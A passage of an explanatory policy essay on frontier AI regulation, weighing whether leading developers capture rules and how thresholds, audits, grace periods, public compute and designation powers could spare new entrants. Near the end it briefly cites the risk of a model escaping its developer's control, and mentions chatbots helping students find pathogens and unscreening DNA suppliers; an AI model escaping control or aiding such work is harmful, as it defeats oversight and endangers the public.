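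The general election was worse for the super PACs. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the most they spent on any close race, and she lost. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The rest of Leading the Future's general election money went mostly to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which the AI networks copied, raise their success rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway.

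Win rates are therefore a poor measure of influence, for the same reason that incumbents' spending is a poor measure of what money buys. Kovacevich says that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results, although one super PAC that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation won all six of its races. Federal lobbying reports don't help much either, because they list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not which clause it wanted changed.

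### The letter on open-weight models

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the July 2026 letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, against restricting open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed, but like Anthropic they depend on selling access to closed models. Cheap open models undercut that business, so a restriction would have protected all three companies to some extent. It would have hurt entrants that publish their weights or build products on open models.

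Nvidia benefits from open models because anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. Google earns most of its money from advertising, rents computing to customers who run open models, and publishes open models of its own. It would gain a little from a restriction on its competitors but could easily do without that gain.

OpenAI had more to lose by signing. It also publishes an open model, but its income comes mainly from its closed ones. Days before the letter, a spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted openness within a "national framework", but did not explain how that would work. OpenAI also continued to oppose distillation. A company gives up nothing by signing a letter if it can still seek similar protection in another way.

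Anthropic publishes no open-weight models and charges premium prices, so it probably had the most to gain from a restriction. Its refusal to sign fits the capture charge equally as well as its long-held view that nobody can recall a dangerous model after release. In his reply to the letter, Amodei wrote that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or other bad actors. Such a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market, so he was arguing against his company's commercial interest. But he also asked for tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, which would slow the same competitors.

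The two companies also differ at state level. In July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, required the findings to be published, and let the attorney general sue. The version OpenAI endorsed lacked these provisions. Members of a cartel would need to agree on the rules they want, and these two companies do not. Their disagreement does not rule out self-interest by either company, because one leading developer can also use a rule against another.

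### Why motive does not settle effect

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law therefore added almost no burden for Anthropic. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety work.

Before SB 53, Anthropic could have abandoned its framework whenever a rival's release made that tempting. Now Anthropic and its rivals can face penalties for ignoring their frameworks. A company that already wants to behave well gains from a rule that stops others from undercutting it, and so does the public. Whether new entrants lose depends on the exemption, which the letter also defended.

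Something similar happened with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986, at least partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The treaty governments signed the next year bound DuPont along with everyone else, and the ozone layer is recovering.

A leader's choices between rules can separate capture from honest agreement, even though its statements about safety cannot. Suppose a legislature is considering two versions of a law requiring audits that cost $2 million a year. Version A covers every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, and version B covers only those that also have revenue above $500 million. A leader with $65 billion in revenue pays the same under both. A startup above the FLOP threshold with $80 million in revenue pays 2.5 per cent of that revenue under A and nothing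 under B. A leader that lobbies for A is therefore asking for a rule that costs it nothing extra but costs a possible rival $2 million a year.

That leader might still be sincerely worried about the startup's model. An offer by the state to pay for the startup's audit would help show whether it is. A company that cares about the danger should accept this, because the audit would still happen, while one that wants protection should resist, because it wanted its rival to bear the cost.

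Other signs of capture are easier to find in the public record. If leading developers had captured the rules, one would expect them and startups to take opposite sides, but most of both opposed SB 1047. One would also expect the leaders to ask legislators to lower the thresholds or narrow the exemptions when the laws come up for revision. Anthropic's federal proposal sets a low compute threshold but exempts developers with little revenue and spending, which is evidence against capture as far as most startups are concerned. Finally, one would expect a leader to lose interest in a rule that applies only to leading developers. The Illinois audit requirement exempts developers with revenue under $500 million, so a leader that defends it when the first audits are due in 2028 will be defending a cost that small entrants don't bear.

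## How to write rules that leave room for entrants

The state safety laws cost most entrants little, but heavier rules are under discussion, and lawmakers can still decide how much of the burden falls on newcomers. Most ways to spare entrants also reduce safety somewhat.

### Duties that rise with size and danger

When every duty begins at the same revenue threshold, a company just below it has a reason to stop growing. In the earlier example, $10 million a year in compliance costs took $50 million of extra revenue to recover. If legislators split the same $10 million into four equal steps, at revenues of $500 million, $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion, each step takes $12.5 million of extra revenue to recover. A company at the first step whose revenue doubles every year adds that much annual revenue in about 13 days.

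Under graduated rules, a mid-sized developer has to meet only some of the requirements, perhaps for years, even though its model may be as dangerous as a leader's. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting cheap duties that give officials early warning, such as incident reports, on the lowest step and expensive ones, such as audits, on higher steps.

Because size is a poor guide to danger, a law can also use different measures for different duties. Compute could determine which models take a quick screening test, the test result could determine which of them need a full safety review, and revenue could determine which developers pay for audits and write long reports. An entrant with a harmless model would take one test and have few other duties.

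Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities themselves bring a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for them. This arrangement avoids that problem by requiring a test of every model above a compute threshold. But a quick test will miss some dangerous models, and nobody will test models trained below the threshold. A company might also split itself into smaller firms to stay under a revenue threshold, though Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts already see through such schemes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law.

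### Who moves the lines

Compute gets cheaper and money loses value, so someone has to update any fixed threshold. Justice Breyer objected to Vermont's contribution limits in *Randall v. Sorrell* partly because they ignored inflation. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year and let a state agency redefine the covered models. If the agency did nothing, the old definition would have stayed in force. Under SB 53, only legislators can change the thresholds, after the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations, which it will do every year starting by 1 January 2027.

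Agencies often miss deadlines, so a rule's default when an agency doesn't act matters a great deal. If the agency had not acted under SB 1047, the law would have covered more developers as compute got cheaper, though the $100 million cost test would have slowed this.

Legislators could instead set the threshold relative to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would now be 10²⁶ FLOP. If the leaders' runs grow fourfold a year, it would reach 4 × 10²⁶ next year and 1.6 × 10²⁷ the year after. The law would still apply mainly to the leaders, but it would stop covering models that officials had thought dangerous a year earlier, even though those models would be no safer. A moving threshold therefore suits reports and audits, while tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, need a threshold that stays fixed or falls.

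The people who reset the lines should not depend on the companies affected. They could serve fixed terms, publish their reasons, and agree not to work for a developer for two years before or after their term. Their budget could come from taxes, so that no company could threaten to withhold it. But many of the people who understand frontier models work for the leading developers, and a board without them might set the lines too high or too low.

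### Time to comply and time to decide

A grace period helps a company that grows faster than it can hire safety staff. In Illinois, audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a less obvious grace period, because it classifies developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year. A company whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March counts as large only from January 2028.

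During the grace period, a company can sell a frontier model without a published safety framework or an outside check. Developers release new models every few months, so a one-year period could cover two or three releases. Legislators can limit the risk by delaying only the paperwork and audits, and requiring incident reports and danger tests from the start. Each company should get the grace period only once, because otherwise it could reorganise to get another.

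If a rule requires approval, approving a model automatically when the agency misses a deadline protects entrants from open-ended review, which is one of the conditions that make a licence a barrier to entry. The safety objection is serious, because in the earlier example of an agency that receives three models a month and can review two, one model in three would go on sale without review. Developers could exploit this by submitting several models at once.

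How long a developer should delay releasing a model depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose a company loses $30 million for each month of delay, and a disaster would cost $1 billion, which is SB 53's property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. If one more month of review were certain to catch the danger, the delay would be worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 3 per cent. The chance is probably lower than that for a model well behind the frontier. Nobody knows the chance for the most capable models, and the damage could far exceed $1 billion.

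The agency's silence could therefore count as approval only for models that pass the screening test. For the others, the agency would have to decide by the deadline and give written reasons, which the developer could challenge in court. If it needed longer, it could let the developer sell to a small group of vetted customers, which would give an entrant some income. An agency short of time might refuse models to meet the deadline, so this version shifts some of the risk back to entrants.

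### Who pays the auditor

Illinois requires each large developer to hire and pay its own auditor, although the fee cannot depend on the result, as McDermott notes. A common fund would spread the cost of audits by ability to pay. If the ten developers in the earlier example of the regulator's costs paid into a $10 million fund in proportion to revenue, the one with $600 million in revenue would pay $30,000.

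If the fund also chose the auditors, no auditor would need to please a developer to win next year's contract, which should make audits more honest. The fund could also stop the leading developers from booking all the qualified firms, which matters because the industry is new. MultiState calculates that the 2028 start gives auditors only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

The main danger is that a tight budget would buy only shallow audits. Developers would also have less reason to keep orderly records if someone else paid for the auditor's hours. Illinois already requires developers to keep every unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five more years, according to DLA Piper (2026), so the fund could help expose poor audits by having a different firm recheck a sample.

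### Filing once and sharing warnings

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a common filing is practical. A developer would send one set of documents to a shared office, and every state would accept it. Levi and colleagues already advise companies to consider how to fit Illinois's requirements into their programmes for the other two states. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from adding rules of their own.

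A common filing would save a developer little today. If one filing takes 300 hours at $150 an hour, three separate filings cost $135,000 and a common one costs $45,000. With fifty states, separate filings would cost $2.25 million and a common one would still cost $45,000. The risk to safety is that any weakness in the common form would affect every state that accepts it. States can guard against this by accepting the same documents while keeping their own power to investigate and to sue over false statements.

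Permission to share safety information can also be much narrower than the antitrust exemption that the leading developers want. A statute could list what companies may discuss, such as new jailbreaks, attempted thefts of model weights and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and exclude prices, release dates and computing plans. Any developer that met basic security standards could join on equal terms, so the leaders could not keep useful warnings to themselves. A government observer would attend the discussions, and the permission would expire unless Congress renewed it. Such a statute would give some legal form to the structured safety talks that Hanley and Rao prefer to an exemption.

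One drawback is that companies could not privately agree to a joint slowdown, even in an emergency. That might be a serious loss if Congress were deadlocked. One compromise would allow a joint delay of up to 90 days if the attorney general approved it in advance and published the terms. Sharing warnings widely also raises the chance of a leak, which is the reason for the security standards.

### Public money for entrants

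French incumbents lost more often when the state refunded part of candidates' spending. The closest equivalents to these refunds in AI are public computing and free testing. An opinion article in CalMatters (2025) compares computing power to a highway system and argues that a public supply would weaken the technology giants' control over it.

California has not built CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that first appeared in SB 1047 and was kept in SB 53. That law calls for a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, but only after legislators provide the money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the state cannot appoint the members until then. The design is due on 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, lists no filing. A group has been seeking donations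 on the funding site Manifund so that it can write the report itself.

California's $351.7 billion budget for 2026–27 mostly continues existing technology projects (StateScoop, 2026). But it includes $400,000 a year to connect emerging industries, such as AI, with universities and federal funding (State of California, *General Government and Statewide Issues*, 2026).

Universities have built more than the state government has. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) reports that in March a shared network called CENIC AIR had 1,044 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, across more than 20 Californian campuses. The UC CalCompute Coalition counts about 5,000 high-end chips in NAIRR, the federal government's pilot of a national research resource. If each of those federal chips sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second and nobody else used them, training a model with 10²⁶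 FLOP would take about 230 days, and training one with 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than six years.

California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to build an AI network for their own use, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). That sum would rent less than a third of the computing needed for one training run of 10²⁶ operations.

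An entrant might not qualify for public computing anyway. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes government schemes for organisations that create public goods, which seems to fit a university better than a startup competing with OpenAI. A French-style refund would help such a startup more. If a developer's model passed its safety tests, the state could repay half the computing cost of the developer's first training run of 10²⁶ operations, a refund of about $35 million. Ten refunds would cost $350 million, roughly a thousandth of California's annual budget.

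An AI refund scheme would need a test of seriousness as simple as the French minimum share of the vote, because a panel that chose the recipients might prefer well-connected applicants. Refunds would also lead more developers to train powerful models, so the state should require them to protect their weights from theft before it pays.

Free testing would be cheaper. For fiscal 2026, congressional negotiators set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and up to $10 million to expand the work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. If a screening test cost $200,000, $10 million would pay for 50 tests. CAISI has announced testing agreements only with large, established developers, so this public support mostly goes to incumbents.

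### When a small developer builds a dangerous model

Every exemption for small developers is based on the assumption that they build safer models. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary. Until then, the law only encourages developers below its compute threshold to report incidents.

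Suppose a startup uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a general-purpose model on data that includes many virology papers, and the model turns out to give expert help with making a pathogen. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the heaviest duties would apply to it. In California, officials could not use SB 53 against it because it falls below the law's compute threshold. If the startup released the model in February 2027, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in its next yearly report, due by January 2028. Legislators could pass a bill in autumn 2028, and it would normally take effect in January 2029. The lower threshold would also cover every harmless model of the same size.

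Designation is faster and affects only the developer with the dangerous model, but it makes the law less predictable. A startup cannot be sure that staying small will keep it exempt, and investors may dislike that uncertainty more than a known cost. A company could also press officials to designate a rival's model. Once the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and a better model may have appeared by then.

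California could adopt the designation power with tighter limits. Officials would have to show that the model gives users a dangerous ability they could not get from models already available. The developer could appeal to a judge within weeks, the duties would cover only the danger officials had found, and the audit fund would pay for the tests. With those limits, a designation power seems better than a fixed line or a very low one. The power would still depend on somebody noticing the danger, which is hard when nobody has to test small models. Officials could buy access to a sample of small models and run the tests themselves.

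Both laws cover general-purpose models, so neither would apply to a tool that only designs proteins or viruses. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose separate measures for Britain, with a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI and defences against the risks from biological design tools.

One possible defence is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify, within an hour, four potential pandemic pathogens and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A screening law would close that gap whichever model a criminal used, and it would cost AI entrants nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour heavy spending on making critical infrastructure harder to attack if dangerous models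 become common. Such defences can't replace rules for developers, because some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, do not involve a supplier that the government can regulate.

### One rule, revised step by step

A hypothetical rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer needs a licence before release, the agency has no deadline for granting or refusing one, and every covered developer pays $1 million a year for an audit. Developers submit 50 models a year, but the agency can review only 24. Halfway through the first year, 13 models are waiting, and a new applicant faces a delay of about six months.

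The table gives the cost of a first release for two of the developers in the earlier comparison of thresholds. Each row adds one revision to the rule and keeps the changes above it. The entrant has $80 million in revenue and loses $30 million for each month of delay. The smaller startup has $30 million in revenue and loses $4 million for each month of delay.

| Change to the rule | Cost to the entrant | Cost to the smaller startup |
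| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $181 million | $25 million |
| Audits only above $500 million in revenue | $180 million | $24 million |
| 30-day deadline, after which silence counts as approval | $30 million | $4 million |
| Free two-week screening test, and full review only for models it flags | $21 million | $2.8 million |

The last row assumes that the test flags one model in ten and that a full review adds at most two months, which makes the average wait 0.7 months. Almost all the savings come from the shorter wait, and the audit exemption adds very little.

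The deadline on its own would be reckless, because 26 of the 50 models would go on sale without a review. Screening removes most of that risk. Suppose five of the 50 models are dangerous, and the test catches four of them and raises one false alarm. The agency can study the five flagged models closely and still carry out 19 other reviews. If it uses those on a random sample of the 45 models that passed, it has a 42 per cent chance of examining the dangerous model that the test missed, though perhaps only after its release. The original rule would have kept that model off the market until it was reviewed, but would have done the same to the other 49.

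The other revisions matter later, or outside the licence:

- An independent board resets the compute and revenue lines every year.
- Officials can designate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP, with the limits suggested for California.
- A company that passes $500 million in revenue has a year before its first audit, and then pays into the common fund.
- Every state accepts the same filing, and developers of any size may share warnings about threats.

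These are the results of the four tests of entrenchment. The entry figures use the earlier example of 100 possible entrants with evenly spread expected profits, and assume that each entrant makes one release.

| Test | Original rule | Revised rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 18 of the 50 firms that would have entered stay out | Two stay out |
| Survival | The wait uses up half of a year's cash | About a fifth, even if the test flags the model |
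| Ranking of the leaders | Everyone waits, but leaders have older models to sell | Leaders wait up to two months longer than followers whose models pass |
| Burden by size | 226 per cent of the entrant's revenue | 26 per cent of the entrant's revenue |

For a leader with $40 billion in revenue, the audit bill would double from $1 million to $2 million, still a negligible share, though delayed sales would cost it more. The entrant's 26 per cent remains a heavy burden, but the entrant could avoid much of it by submitting its model two weeks before the rest of the product was ready.

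The ranking could change only if the test measures how much danger a model adds to what is already available, because followers' models would then usually pass. The entry figures also don't account for the price of computing, which would keep many of the 100 firms out under either rule.

The pass mark of the screening test is the weakest point of the revised rule. If officials became more cautious and the test flagged half of all models, the entrant's average wait would rise to 1.5 months and its cost to $45 million. The agency would also need to do 25 full reviews a year but can manage only 24, so the queue would start to grow again. The board that resets the compute line should therefore also set the pass mark and publish how many models fail.
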